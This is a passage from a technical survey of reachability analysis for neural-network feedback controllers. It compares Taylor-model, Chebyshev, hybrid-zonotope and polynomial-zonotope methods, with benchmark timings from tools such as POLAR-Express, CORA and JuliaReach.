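The Taylor model of the network is then a·x + (b₁ + b₂)/2, with a remainder of ±(b₂ - b₁)/2. Substituting the state's Taylor model for x gives the control input in terms of the original variables. The network contributes a single remainder, instead of separate remainders for each neuron, which later layers would enlarge.

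The shared slope makes the bounds looser. For a single ReLU, it gives the same band as the zonotope method, and that band allows negative outputs. The remainder must also cover all of the controller's curvature. For a single tanh neuron, the best line leaves a remainder of about ±0.054 on inputs between -1 and 1, but only about ±0.00008 between -0.1 and 0.1. Linear bounds can therefore be very accurate as long as the sets stay small.

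### POLAR-Express against six other tools

In 2023 Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with six tools on the same machine. The table shows how many seconds each tool took to prove the required property on five of the benchmarks, all with tanh or sigmoid controllers. The last column is for α,β-CROWN and Flow\* used together, where α,β-CROWN bounds the control input by an interval and Flow\* analyses the plant.

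| Benchmark | State variables | POLAR-Express | Verisig 2.0 | JuliaReach | CORA | α,β-CROWN and Flow\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | 0.52 | 24.3 | 19.5 | 2.7 | Unknown |
| Cruise control | 6 | 2.8 | 1,980 | Unknown | 3.7 | Unknown |
| Attitude control | 6 | 8.6 | Unknown | 19.9 | 1.9 | Unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 5 | 45.5 | Unknown | 37.3 | 33.5 | Unknown |
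| Quadrotor | 12 | 529 | Unknown | Unknown | Invalid | Unknown |

POLAR-Express settled all 29 instances in the full comparison, proving the property in 25 and disproving it in 4. CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, was faster on docking and took less than a quarter of POLAR-Express's time on attitude control. On the quadrotor, however, CORA's sets did not contain all the simulated runs, so they were not a valid over-approximation.

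The combination of α,β-CROWN and Flow\* settled only 2 of the 29 instances. α,β-CROWN computes tight bounds on a network's output, but the combination failed on the other 27 because an interval of control inputs does not record which state leads to which input. CROWN-Reach starts from similar bounds but keeps them as functions of the state, so it avoids losing this link between state and input.

POLAR-Express's developers ran these tests and tuned every tool's settings for each benchmark, but the other tools' developers might have found better ones. JuliaReach's times also include memory allocation, which took up most of each run, so they are a poor measure of how fast its set computations are.

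Running POLAR-Express on twelve threads cut its time on the quadrotor benchmark from 1,007 to 529 seconds, and the controller still accounted for 60% of the shorter time. On some of the smallest benchmarks, it ran faster with a single thread, because managing the extra threads took more time than they saved.

### A remainder that explodes

POLAR's remainders can still grow rapidly. In *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022) traced them step by step on a plant with two state variables that both start between 0.7 and 0.9. From the third time step to the fourth, the controller's remainder grew from ±0.98 to ±4.47, and the plant's grew from ±0.17 to ±0.46.

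The wider set of states makes the approximation of the controller less accurate at the next step. The error of a degree-3 Taylor polynomial grows roughly with the fourth power of the set's width, so doubling the width can multiply the error by 16.

Tian and colleagues conclude that most of the excess comes from approximating the network. Their trace supports this for the controller they used, but other controllers behave very differently. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, POLAR-Express verified four other controllers with the same plant and initial set, each over ten control steps in less than two seconds.

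Their solution is to add a layer at the start of the controller network that replaces the exact state with the grid cell it lies in, and to train the network with this layer in place. All states in a cell then produce the same control input, so the program can run the network once per cell and needs no remainder for the network. The reachable set becomes a list of boxes, and the program merges neighbouring boxes to keep the list from growing exponentially. This does not help with a controller already trained without this layer.

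### Why a higher degree may not help

Raising the degree of a Taylor polynomial can narrow a wide remainder, as it did for POLAR's quadrotor. Xie and Alanwar (2026) prove in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that this stops working once the range of inputs is too wide.

The limit comes from the sigmoid's behavior at complex inputs, even though the states and inputs are all real. The sigmoid's denominator, 1 + e⁻ˣ, is never zero for real x, but it is zero at x = πi and x = -πi, so the function has singularities there, called poles. A Taylor series converges only within a disc that contains no singularity, so the series of σ around zero converges only for inputs within π (about 3.14) of zero.

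On the range from -4 to 4, adding terms therefore makes the approximation worse. At either end of this range, the x term has size 1.00, the x³ term 1.33 and the x⁹ term 5.60. The table shows the largest error of three kinds of polynomial over the range.

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

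A Chebyshev polynomial matches the function at points spread over the whole range, whereas a Taylor polynomial matches its value and derivatives at the centre. Chebyshev polynomials converge if some ellipse around the range contains no singularity. The ellipse can always be made flat enough to exclude a pole that lies off the real line.

Xie and Alanwar's theorem turns this into a limit on the sets a program can handle. Let d be the distance from the centre of the range to the nearest poles, and let the user set the largest acceptable remainder, the tolerance. For a range that extends a distance w on either side of its centre:

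- **Taylor:** at high degree N, the largest w that meets the tolerance is about d · tolerance^(1/N). For a tolerance below 1, this approaches d as N grows but never exceeds it.
- **Chebyshev:** every w meets the tolerance if the degree is high enough. For wide ranges, the necessary degree grows roughly in proportion to w/d.

For the sigmoid function on a range centred at zero, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and degree 32, the largest w is about 2.1 for Taylor polynomials and 5.1 for Chebyshev polynomials. Steeper neurons have nearer poles, so the limit d for tanh(10x) is only 0.16 for a range centred at zero. Because d is larger for ranges centred elsewhere, Taylor polynomials do worst where the neuron switches between its low and high values.

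### The effect in a control loop

To test whether this matters in practice, Xie and Alanwar changed only the program's polynomials for the nonlinear functions. Their main benchmark is TORA, the cart with a rotating weight from the table above. They enlarged the published initial set until the analysis could no longer finish.

With a sigmoid controller, Taylor polynomials of degree 4 and degree 8 both failed at 76.2 times the published size, while Chebyshev polynomials of degree 4 worked up to 102.2 times. With a tanh controller, the limits were 108 times for Taylor polynomials and 181 times for Chebyshev polynomials. However, a Taylor run in the same experiments succeeded at 116 times the published size, so the 108 figure may be several per cent too low.

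At 82 times the published size, the Taylor and Chebyshev methods gave nearly the same sets for the first five steps with the sigmoid controller. The Taylor set was 1.7 times as wide at step 7 and 3.6 times at step 9, and the Taylor analysis failed at step 10. The Chebyshev set stayed bounded through all ten steps but ended up about eight times as wide as the true set.

At the published size, the results agreed to eight significant digits. On plants described by polynomials, they were identical in 280 pairs of runs, because the program has no nonlinear function to approximate. There was no gain with a ReLU controller either, and Chebyshev polynomials did slightly worse on single ReLU layers. The theorem does not apply to ReLU, which has a kink on the real line.

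Outside TORA, the gains from Chebyshev polynomials were small. They allowed initial sets 5% larger for a cruise controller and 7% to 22% larger for a pendulum and two other nonlinear plants. Some earlier runs had shown gains of 33% to 38%, but these shrank once Xie and Alanwar gave the Taylor version tighter error bounds. In one test, Taylor polynomials covered the same initial set as Chebyshev polynomials after the set was split once, but took about twice as long.

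It is also unclear how much POLAR would gain from Chebyshev polynomials. Xie and Alanwar compared two versions of their own program, which treats the plant as a sequence of fixed numerical steps and does not bound the error of those steps. POLAR encloses the plant's continuous motion and can switch to Bernstein polynomials where Taylor polynomials approximate poorly. In the table for the range from -4 to 4, the degree-4 Bernstein polynomial already removes almost nine-tenths of the Taylor error.

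The program puts the remainders in a new box at every step, and the resulting wrapping effect limits both kinds of polynomial. For a plant with a steep sigmoid term, both versions failed once this box was about 1 wide, even though the true sets stayed small and eventually shrank to a point. At degree 8 and above, they failed at about the same size of initial set, so neither a higher degree nor a better polynomial would have helped. Xie and Alanwar expect QR preconditioning, which Taylor model programs already use for plants, to remove this limit, but they have not yet tested it.

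## Constrained and hybrid zonotopes, 2022 to 2026

With a ReLU controller and a linear plant, the exact reachable set is a union of polytopes. Exact methods originally stored this union as a list, which can grow exponentially. Since 2022, researchers have also stored it as a single hybrid zonotope, whose description can grow by a fixed amount per control step. Hybrid zonotopes extend constrained zonotopes, which Scott and colleagues introduced in 2016 to represent intersections exactly.

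### Equations on the factors

A constrained zonotope is a zonotope whose factors must also satisfy linear equations:

Z = { c + Gβ : -1 ≤ βᵢ ≤ 1, Aβ = b }

The equations on a constrained zonotope's coefficients allow it to be asymmetric, so it can represent any bounded polytope. Star sets can represent the same shapes using inequalities on the coefficients instead.

Raghuraman and Koeln (2020), in *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes*, show how to cut such a set with an inequality. In their example, a zonotope centred on the origin has generators (1, 0) and (1, 2), and the cut is 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3. In terms of the factors, the left-hand side is 3β₁ + 5β₂, which ranges from -8 to 8. The program adds a factor β₃ with a generator of zero, so that β₃ does not move any point, and the equation

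3β₁ + 5β₂ + 5.5β₃ = -2.5

Since β₃ lies between -1 and 1, the sum 3β₁ + 5β₂ can now only lie between -8 and 3, as the cut requires. Each cut therefore adds one generator and one equation.

The intersection of two constrained zonotopes in n dimensions has the generators and equations of both, plus n equations that set a point in one equal to a point in the other. Their Minkowski sum also has the generators and equations of both, but no added equations. A linear map does not change the number of generators or equations.

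As with stars, finding the exact range of a coordinate requires solving linear programs. Raghuraman and Koeln recommend checking whether a cut removes anything before applying it, since a redundant cut lengthens the description without shrinking the set.

### Removing generators and equations

A program can sometimes shorten the description without changing the set. It stacks each generator on top of the matching column of A and merges any stacked vectors that are parallel.

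It can also solve one equation for one factor and substitute the result into the rest of the description, which removes one generator and one equation. Substitution preserves the relation between the factors but no longer confines the eliminated factor to the range from -1 to 1, so the set may grow, by an amount that depends on the factor chosen. In the example above, the cut set has an area of 6.33. Eliminating β₃ undoes the cut and gives the original zonotope, with an area of 8, while eliminating β₂ gives 8.8 and eliminating β₁ gives 14.7. In *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu (2022) choose the equation and factor whose removal changes the set least in Hausdorff distance.

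Constrained zonotopes are convex, so a single one cannot exactly represent a nonconvex reachable set. *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* presents Zhang and Xu's earlier method for neural loops, which computes exact reachable sets as lists of constrained zonotopes, much as other programs use lists of star sets.

### Factors with only two values

In 2021 Bird, Pangborn and colleagues added binary factors, which can only be -1 or 1. For example, 2s + β, where s is binary and β takes any value from -1 to 1, describes the two intervals from -3 to -1 and from 1 to 3. Adding a term 4s₂ gives four intervals. Ten binary factors and one continuous factor, with 11 generators in total, can describe 1,024 separate intervals.

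A hybrid zonotope with m binary factors is the union of 2ᵐ constrained zonotopes, one for each combination of the factors' values. Many of these may be empty, because the equations can have no solution for some combinations. *Moving Horizon Estimation of Hybrid Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2026) notes that hybrid zonotopes can represent any finite union of bounded polytopes, and that their linear maps, Minkowski sums and intersections are also hybrid zonotopes.

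### Exponential growth in 2022

Zhang and Xu's 2022 method splits the set at each unstable neuron, as star methods do, and then joins the two halves into one hybrid zonotope. If each half has m binary factors, the result has 2m + 1, because it keeps the factors of both halves and adds one to select between them. After N unstable neurons, the set can have 2^N - 1 binary factors, and the number of continuous generators grows like 4^N. For 20 unstable neurons, that is 1,048,575 binary factors and about 10¹² continuous generators after a single control step. A list of stars would contain at most 1,048,576 stars, so in the worst case joining the pieces into one hybrid zonotope does not make the description smaller.

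The method did well on a small problem, in which Zhang and Xu computed two control steps of a double integrator, a plant whose two state variables are position and speed. The excess in the table is the final set's size minus the exact set's size, divided by the exact set's size.

| Method | Seconds | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid zonotopes | 0.146 | 0 |
| List of constrained zonotopes | 0.312 | 0 |
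| Linear programs, Everett and colleagues | 0.032 | 3.34 |
| Linear programs, initial set divided | 2.30 | 0.23 |
| Semidefinite programs | 109 | 0.79 |
| Semidefinite programs, initial set divided | 5,223 | 0.33 |

Two steps from a small initial set are too few to show how the method scales, because the growth that Zhang and Xu warn about would appear later.

### One neuron as a set

Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, avoided the doubling by representing the network by its graph, the set of all pairs of an input and its output. For one ReLU neuron, the graph consists of two line segments. They took a parallelogram that has both segments as edges, and two shifted copies that each touch the original along a different one of these segments. A binary factor selects one copy, and intersecting that copy with the original leaves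 one segment. The factor's two values together give the whole graph.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, reach the same size by joining the two segments directly. For an input z between -1 and 1 and an output y, their construction is

z = ½(1 - β₁ - β₂ - s)

y = ½(1 - β₂)

β₁ + β₃ + s = 1

β₂ + β₄ - s = 1

If s = 1, the neuron is off. The last equation forces β₂ and β₄ to be 1, so y = 0, but β₁ is still free, so z can be anything from -1 to 0. If s = -1, the neuron is on. The other equation forces β₁ to be 1, so z = y, with values from 0 to 1.

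Both constructions use four continuous generators, one binary generator and two equations for each neuron. A third equation sets the neuron's input equal to the weighted sum from the previous layer. A network with N neurons therefore needs 4N continuous generators, N binary generators and 3N equations, plus generators for the network's own input. The description grows linearly with N because adding a neuron does not duplicate the existing description.

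### One step of the loop

Let F be the graph of the controller, a set of pairs of a state and a control input. Given the reachable set R at step k, the program does the following:

1. Intersect F with R, so that the state in each pair has to be a reachable one. This adds n equations.
2. Apply the matrix [A B] to each pair (x, u), which gives Ax + Bu.

The result is the exact reachable set at step k+1, because each control input stays paired with its state. The program builds F once, over a region large enough to contain all the states, and reuses it at every step.

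In the opening section's example, a single neuron adds ReLU(x₁) to the second coordinate of a square. If α₁ and α₂ are the square's factors, the next state is (α₁, α₂ + y). The three equations are the two above and α₁ = z, with z written in terms of β₁, β₂ and s. If the program builds the graph directly on the square, the set takes 40 numbers, compared with 42 for the two stars. The difference becomes large only after more splits. After 20 steps, the loop x′ = 1 - 2|x| produces 1,048,576 stars, but its hybrid zonotope has 181 continuous generators, 40 binary generators and 140 equations.

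Each step adds n + 4N continuous generators, N binary generators and n + 3N equations. After 50 steps, the set for a linear plant with six state variables and a controller with 100 neurons has about 20,300 continuous generators, 5,000 binary generators and 15,300 equations. A full table of the equations' coefficients would have 387 million entries, nearly all of them zero, because each equation involves only a neuron and the layer or state that feeds it.

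Siefert, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition*, extend this to nonlinear plants by also building a graph of the plant. They break the plant's equations into functions of one or two variables and enclose each function in a union of small polytopes. For example, they approximate the sine curve between -4 and 4 with 20 line segments. Memory still grows linearly with the number of steps, but the result is an over-approximation.

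### Where the exponential went

The 5,000 binary factors have 2^5000 combinations, as many as the worst-case number of stars for the cruise-control benchmark. The program builds the set without examining any of these combinations, and has to account for them only when someone queries the set.

A safety test at one step intersects the hybrid zonotope with the unsafe region and checks whether the result is empty. The intersection is nonempty if some choice of continuous and binary factors satisfies all the equations, and searching for such a choice is a mixed-integer linear program. These problems are NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Finding the exact upper or lower bound of a state variable, or testing whether a given state is reachable, also requires solving a mixed-integer program.

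To avoid trying every combination, solvers commonly start by letting every binary factor take any value between -1 and 1, which leaves a linear program. For the neuron above, this replaces the graph with its triangle relaxation. If the linear program has no solution, the set is empty. Otherwise, the solver fixes one binary factor at -1 and then at 1, and solves both cases. In the square example, the state (0, 1.3) lies in the dent above the reachable set, so the relaxed problem has a solution. Neither case has one, so three linear programs rule the state out.

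The number of possible combinations is a poor measure of difficulty. In the loop x′ = 1 - 2|x|, more than a million combinations are feasible after 20 steps, but solving a single relaxed linear program is enough to prove that the state never exceeds 1. A question is hard when the relaxed set overlaps the unsafe region, the exact set does not, and the solver must fix many neurons to show this.

The equations can also exclude almost every combination, though the solver still has to find the feasible ones. Ortiz and colleagues built the graph of a network with two inputs and 40 neurons, and only 829 of its 2⁴⁰ combinations were feasible. Hanin and Rolnick's formula for random networks gives a similar number, 800 regions. In a double-integrator loop with 12 neurons, starting from a square 0.5 wide, only 8 of 2⁶⁰ combinations were feasible over five steps.

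### Time to build and time to answer

Zhang, Zhang and Xu measured the two kinds of work separately. They computed backward reachable sets, which contain the states that lead to a chosen target after a given number of steps. If the target is the unsafe region and none of these sets overlaps the initial set, the loop is safe for those steps. Their controllers had 15 hidden neurons, plus two ReLUs per control input to keep that input within its limits. The table gives the size of the set after five steps and the total times for all five steps.

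| Plant | Continuous generators | Binary generators | Equations | Seconds to build | Seconds to test safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 352 | 85 | 265 | 0.045 | 0.639 |
| Ground robot, 4 state variables | 404 | 95 | 305 | 0.012 | 0.745 |

Testing safety took 14 times as long as building the sets for the double integrator and 64 times as long for the robot, but the total was still under a second. For the double integrator, two methods based on linear programs took 1.2 and 11.7 seconds to compute looser sets, and both raised a false alarm. The exact method was faster and more precise here, though it ran in MATLAB on the paper's machine, while the other two were Python programs with default settings.

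Part of the solver's work on the double integrator may have been avoidable, because Zhang and colleagues built the graph with every neuron's input allowed to range from -400 to 400. Such wide limits make the triangles in the relaxed problem very large, so the solver can rule out less without fixing binary factors, though they do not make the exact set any larger.

### Removing binary factors

With tighter bounds, a neuron may turn out to be stable, so that its graph is a single segment needing one continuous generator and no binary factor. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems With Tunable Accuracy and Efficiency*, find the exact bounds by solving two mixed-integer programs per neuron, or 40 for a layer of 20 neurons, though the method needs to avoid such programs. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural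 Networks* uses CROWN's quicker bounds instead. The set is still exact because the bounds only have to contain each neuron's true range.

Bird and colleagues proposed removing redundant binary factors from a finished set. For example, a factor with the same value in every feasible combination can become a constant. In Ortiz and colleagues' loop with eight feasible combinations, three binary factors would be enough to number the pieces. But the program must first find the feasible combinations, and the method cannot remove any factor that the exact set needs.

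The program can go further and relax a binary factor permanently, letting it take any value between -1 and 1. The binary generator becomes continuous, and the set may grow. Zhang and Xu tested this on one step of a plant with four state variables. The relaxed set was 8% larger than the exact one and took 0.079 seconds to compute instead of 0.062, so any saving would have to come from later steps or queries.

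Zhang and Xu also state as a theorem that relaxing all the binary factors in their 2022 construction gives the convex hull of the reachable set. The theorem holds for one unstable neuron but can fail for two. Suppose x lies between -1 and 1 and a layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(x + 0.5). After the first neuron is processed, the relaxed set of pairs (ReLU(x), x + 0.5) is a triangle that contains the point (0.25, 0). The second neuron leaves this point unchanged, but the point lies outside the convex hull of the layer's true outputs.

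*Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) calls a hybrid zonotope sharp if its convex relaxation equals its convex hull. With a sharp description, a single linear program gives the exact maximum of any state variable. The linear-size encoding of a network is generally not sharp, because its relaxation bounds each neuron separately with a triangle.

### A limit on the number of binary factors

Later methods choose which neurons to relax. The 2024 method has two settings. One lets the program merge neurons whose outputs lie in nearly the same range and add the resulting error to the next layer. The other lets it relax a neuron whose input range extends much further on one side of zero than the other. With a threshold of 0.1, the program relaxes a neuron whose inputs run from -0.1 to 1 but keeps one whose inputs run from -1 to 1. This test depends only on the ratio of the two sides, so the program would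 also relax a neuron with inputs from -10 to 100, even though the triangle used to relax it has an area of 500. The result is exact when both settings are zero.

The March 2026 method for recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, ranks neurons by triangle area instead. It works as follows:

1. Bound the input of every neuron at every time step with CROWN.
2. Score each unstable neuron by the area of its triangle.
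3. Keep the N_b neurons with the highest scores exact, across all layers and time steps.
4. Replace the rest with their triangles.

Raising the limit N_b never enlarges the set, and the set is exact once N_b reaches the number of unstable neurons. The limit also caps the number of combinations at 2^N_b. With 5,000 unstable neurons and N_b = 20, there are at most 1,048,576 combinations instead of 2^5000.

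Relaxing a neuron makes its binary generator continuous and keeps its equations, so the number of generators stays the same and the description gets no shorter. In this example, the set would still have about 25,000 generators and 15,000 equations, and every linear program the solver runs would have to include them.

The method's main test is a pair of carts joined by springs, with four state variables. One recurrent network with four memory units models the plant, and another with eight is the controller. The cumulative number of unstable neurons at steps 2 to 5 was 3, 5, 6 and 9. Setting N_b = 9 therefore gave the exact sets, with at most 512 combinations, while N_b = 2 allowed at most four and gave visibly larger sets. The test confirms that the limit works as intended, but the paper shows the difference only in plots and reports neither running times nor a measure of the excess, so readers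 can't tell how much time a given loss of precision saves. With only nine unstable neurons, an exact analysis would probably have been quick.

### Whether the set counts as computed

A hybrid zonotope from the exact method contains exactly the reachable states. An instruction to start from the initial set and apply the plant and the network 50 times describes the same set with fewer numbers. The equations of the hybrid zonotope largely restate those of the network, one neuron at a time, so linear growth in memory does not show that the program has done the hard part of the analysis.

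*Shared Situational Awareness Using Hybrid Zonotopes with Confidence Metric* (2025) points out that even for a constrained zonotope, which is a simpler set, listing the corners can take exponential time. But verification rarely needs the corners. It needs to test whether the set overlaps an unsafe region, which takes a single linear program if the set is a constrained zonotope or a star and the unsafe region is a polytope. A list of stars takes one linear program per star, so most of the exponential work is done once the list is built, whereas with a hybrid zonotope most of it may remain after the set is built.

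Postponing the work lets the solver separate only the cases that matter to the question, whereas a star method splits at every switching surface that the set crosses, even far from the unsafe region. But each new question starts another search. Faster solvers help, but only some can prove safety. *Hybrid System Planning using a Mixed-Integer ADMM Heuristic and Hybrid Zonotopes* (2026) uses a heuristic, which might find an unsafe state quickly. If the heuristic finds nothing, the set may still contain an unsafe state.

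For verification, it makes more sense to count such a set as computed only when the solver has answered the safety question, and to include the solver's time in the total runtime. By this standard, hybrid zonotopes gave exact answers in under a second for loops with up to 95 binary factors. The cruise-control controller would need up to 5,000 binary factors over its 50 steps, and it is hard to predict from the results at 95 how long a solver would take with that many.

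## Polynomial zonotopes for curved reachable sets, 2023 to 2026

Hybrid zonotopes can represent flat-sided pieces exactly, but a nonlinear plant curves those pieces, and approximating a curved set closely takes many flat-sided ones. Polynomial zonotopes describe curved sets directly by allowing products and powers of a zonotope's factors. Althoff introduced them in 2013 for nonlinear plants without networks. His version reserved a generator for every product of factors up to a chosen degree. With 20 factors and degree 10, this takes 30,045,015 generators, even if all but one of them are zero. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* introduced a version that stores only the generators that occur, along with a table of their exponents. Later work on neural loops uses this sparse version.

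### Two kinds of generator

A sparse polynomial zonotope has a centre c, dependent generators g₁, …, gₕ, independent generators d₁, …, d_q and a matrix E of exponents:

PZ = { c + Σᵢ (α₁^E₁ᵢ · … · αₚ^Eₚᵢ) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼdⱼ : -1 ≤ αₖ, βⱼ ≤ 1 }

A factor α can appear in many terms, while each β scales a single generator. The order is (h + q)/n, which counts both kinds of generator. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, give this example in the plane:

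(4, 4) + (2, 0)α₁ + (1, 2)α₂ + (2, 2)α₁³α₂ + (1, 0)β₁

Without the β₁ term, each fixed value of α₁ gives a line segment as α₂ varies. At α₁ = -1 the segment is horizontal and joins (1, 4) to (3, 4). At α₁ = 0 it joins (3, 2) to (5, 6), and at α₁ = 1 it joins (3, 0) to (9, 8). The segment turns and lengthens as α₁ increases, and the end that starts at (1, 4) traces an S-shaped curve. The β₁ term widens the whole shape by 1 to the left and right. The full set extends from 0 to 10 horizontally, while a zonotope with the same four generators, each with its own factor, extends from -2 to 10.

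The set described by any Taylor model is also a polynomial zonotope. The polynomial's variables become the dependent factors, and the remainder box becomes n independent generators. The main difference is that a linear map transforms independent generators exactly, much as it does symbolic remainders, whereas a plain interval remainder has to be boxed again after each map.

### What the shared factors preserve

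*Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* illustrates the benefit with the plant dx/dt = -x + x², starting between -1 and 1. After one time unit, the linear part of the solution contributes 0.368α and the quadratic part 0.632α², before error terms. Since both parts share α, their sum lies between -0.054 and 1. A zonotope cannot represent α², so α² must be replaced with a new independent factor, which widens the range to between -0.368 and 1.

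On a drivetrain model with 11 state variables, this precision also saved time. Verifying the specification took 15 seconds with sparse polynomial zonotopes, without splitting the set. It took 93 seconds with quadratic zonotopes, which allow products of at most two factors, and 221 seconds with zonotopes, which had to be split. For a van der Pol oscillator, all three methods finished within 17 seconds, but only the sparse polynomial zonotopes were tight enough to prove, without splitting, that the oscillation stays bounded. A gene regulation model took 6 seconds with 12 state variables and 122 seconds with 48.

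### Growth by multiplication

Linear maps do not lengthen the description, but quadratic functions can. If a set has 20 dependent generators, squaring it produces 20 · 21/2 = 210 products, so a quadratic function of the set can have 20 + 210 = 230 dependent generators. Applying a second quadratic function to the result can give 26,795. Merging terms with the same exponents reduces this to at most 10,625 if each of the original 20 generators has its own factor, raised to the first power. A third quadratic function raises that limit to about 3.1 million.

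The number of independent generators also grows. Starting from 20 dependent and 20 independent generators, one quadratic produces 630 independent generators: the original 20, 400 products of a dependent and an independent generator, and 210 products among the independent ones. The program gives each product a new factor, so it no longer tracks how the products depend on each other.

A controller with three hidden layers applies three quadratics at each control step, which multiplies the degree by 8. After ten steps without any cuts, the degree would exceed a billion, even without counting the plant's own nonlinear terms.

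### The closed-loop method

Kochdumper and colleagues start each control step with the current set of states and send it through the network layer by layer. For each neuron, the program does the following:

1. Apply the weights and bias, which is exact.
2. Enclose the neuron's input in an interval from l to u.
3. Choose a quadratic a₁x² + a₂x + a₃ that approximates the activation function on this interval.
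4. Evaluate the quadratic on the set.
5. Bound the difference between the quadratic and the activation function, and add it as a new independent generator.

The program skips the last three steps for a stable ReLU neuron because it is already linear. For an unstable one, the program can use u(x - l)²/(u - l)², which has zero value and zero slope at x = l and equals u at x = u. It then finds the error exactly by checking a few points. For sigmoid and tanh, it fits a quadratic to ten sampled values and bounds the error from many more samples, using a limit on how much the function can change between neighboring samples.

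In the opening section's example, a neuron adds ReLU(x₁) to the second coordinate of a square. The quadratic is (x₁ + 1)²/4, which is also POLAR's degree-2 polynomial for this range. Once lowered by 0.125, it leaves an error of ±0.125, so the next state is

(α₁, 0.125 + α₂ + 0.5α₁ + 0.25α₁² + 0.125β)

This set takes 16 numbers to store. Its area is 4.5, the same as that of the convex hull of the exact pieces. The exact set has a dent at x₁ = 0, where its upper edge is at 1, compared with 1.25 for the polynomial zonotope and 1.5 for the hull. But the polynomial zonotope extends down to -1.25, while the exact set and the hull stop at -1.

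The fit is worse when the interval is lopsided around zero. For inputs from -1 to 10, this quadratic leaves an error of ±1.05, while the straight line that zonotope methods use leaves only ±0.45. A program can compute several approximations and keep the one with the smallest error.

The set of control inputs shares its factors with the set of states, so the program can stack the two and keep each input paired with its state. It then treats the input as an additional state variable that stays constant until the next control step. To compute how the plant moves, it replaces the plant's equations with a Taylor polynomial and treats the approximation error as an unknown disturbance. The error and the reachable set depend on each other, so the program guesses an error set, enlarges it and checks that it covers the actual error. In the earlier tests without networks, one to three attempts were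 enough.

### Benchmarks

The table shows some of the running times, in seconds, that Kochdumper and colleagues report. B2 and B5 are small test systems from earlier papers.

| Benchmark | State variables | Activation | Polynomial zonotopes | Fastest other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | ReLU | 13 | 30 (Sherlock) |
| Unicycle | 3 | ReLU | 3 | 93 (JuliaReach) |
| Airplane | 12 | ReLU | 7 | 29 (JuliaReach) |
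| Cruise control | 6 | ReLU | 2 | 1 (JuliaReach) |
| Cruise control | 6 | tanh | 2 | 312 (POLAR) |
| B5 | 3 | sigmoid | 2 | 25 (POLAR) |
| B2 | 2 | tanh | Failed | 3 (POLAR) |

The times for the other tools come from their developers' papers, so they were measured on other computers. The difference in hardware matters less for a 30-fold gap than for a twofold one, but implementation also affects speed. In the later comparison on a single machine, POLAR-Express was slightly faster on cruise control than CORA, which contains the polynomial zonotope method. Most of POLAR's apparent disadvantage on cruise control therefore probably came from its early implementation rather than from Taylor models.

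For the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have six hidden layers, Kochdumper and colleagues used quadratics only in the first two layers and straight lines in the rest, and they split the input set. The program then solved each of five sample problems in less than half a second, about as fast as the best tools on some of them.

### Reducing and restructuring

The program limits the order to keep the description short. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* suggests a default of 50, which allows 600 generators for a plant with 12 state variables. To reduce the order, the program picks the shortest generators of both kinds, encloses their terms in a zonotope, and encloses that zonotope in a box whose n sides become independent generators. A term with only even exponents is never negative, so the program shifts the centre by half the term's generator and keeps the other half as a new generator.

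The reduction replaces the term 0.25α₁² in the example above with 0.125 + 0.125β′, where β′ is a new factor. The set is no longer curved and becomes the zonotope that the straight-line method produces, with an area of 5. High powers usually have short generators, so the reduction also tends to keep the degree low without a separate limit.

Each reduction enlarges the independent part, which later nonlinear steps handle less precisely. For example, if a state x in [-1, 1] is stored as a dependent factor α, then x + x² lies between -0.25 and 2. If x is stored as an independent factor β, the program treats β² as unrelated to β and gets a range from -1 to 2. Restructuring therefore encloses all the independent generators in a parallelotope with n generators and gives these new dependent factors. This enlarges the set once but makes later steps tighter.

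The program restructures when the volume of the box around the independent part becomes too large relative to that of the box around the dependent part. The threshold for this ratio was 0.01 in the van der Pol test and 1 in the gene and spacecraft tests. A very low threshold can make the result worse because every restructuring adds some excess. Restructuring was enabled in all the published tests, so how much it contributes to the gain over ordinary zonotopes is unknown.

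### Raising the degree in selected layers

The program can also use fewer generators by applying curved approximations only where they help. *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) starts by approximating every neuron with a straight line. If the output set overlaps the unsafe region, the method scores each neuron by multiplying its approximation error by its sensitivity (how strongly a small change at that neuron affects the network's output). It then raises the polynomial degree for the neurons with the highest scores and repeats the analysis.

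The method can raise the polynomial degree for single neurons or for a whole layer. All neurons in a layer share a list of terms, so the highest degree in the layer determines the number of generators. Once one neuron uses a cubic, using cubics for the others adds no generators. Ladner and Althoff found that refining whole layers usually gave better results.

A higher degree requires cutting the number of generators further beforehand. If a layer may produce at most a million generators, the set that enters it can have about 1,000 at degree 2, 100 at degree 3 and 16 at degree 5. In tests on random sigmoid networks, these reductions eventually made the sets grow out of control. The combined score delayed this longest. For the deeper networks, it gave the tightest result in 6 to 10 out of 10 cases, and the method was up to a thousand times faster than raising the degree everywhere.

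Ladner and Althoff also tested the method on a quadrotor loop with 12 state variables. With straight lines in every layer, the analysis took 15 seconds, but the set grew too large after a few steps. Raising the degree in the first hidden layer was enough to prove that the quadrotor reaches its target altitude. This took 296 seconds, compared with 1,533 seconds for POLAR.

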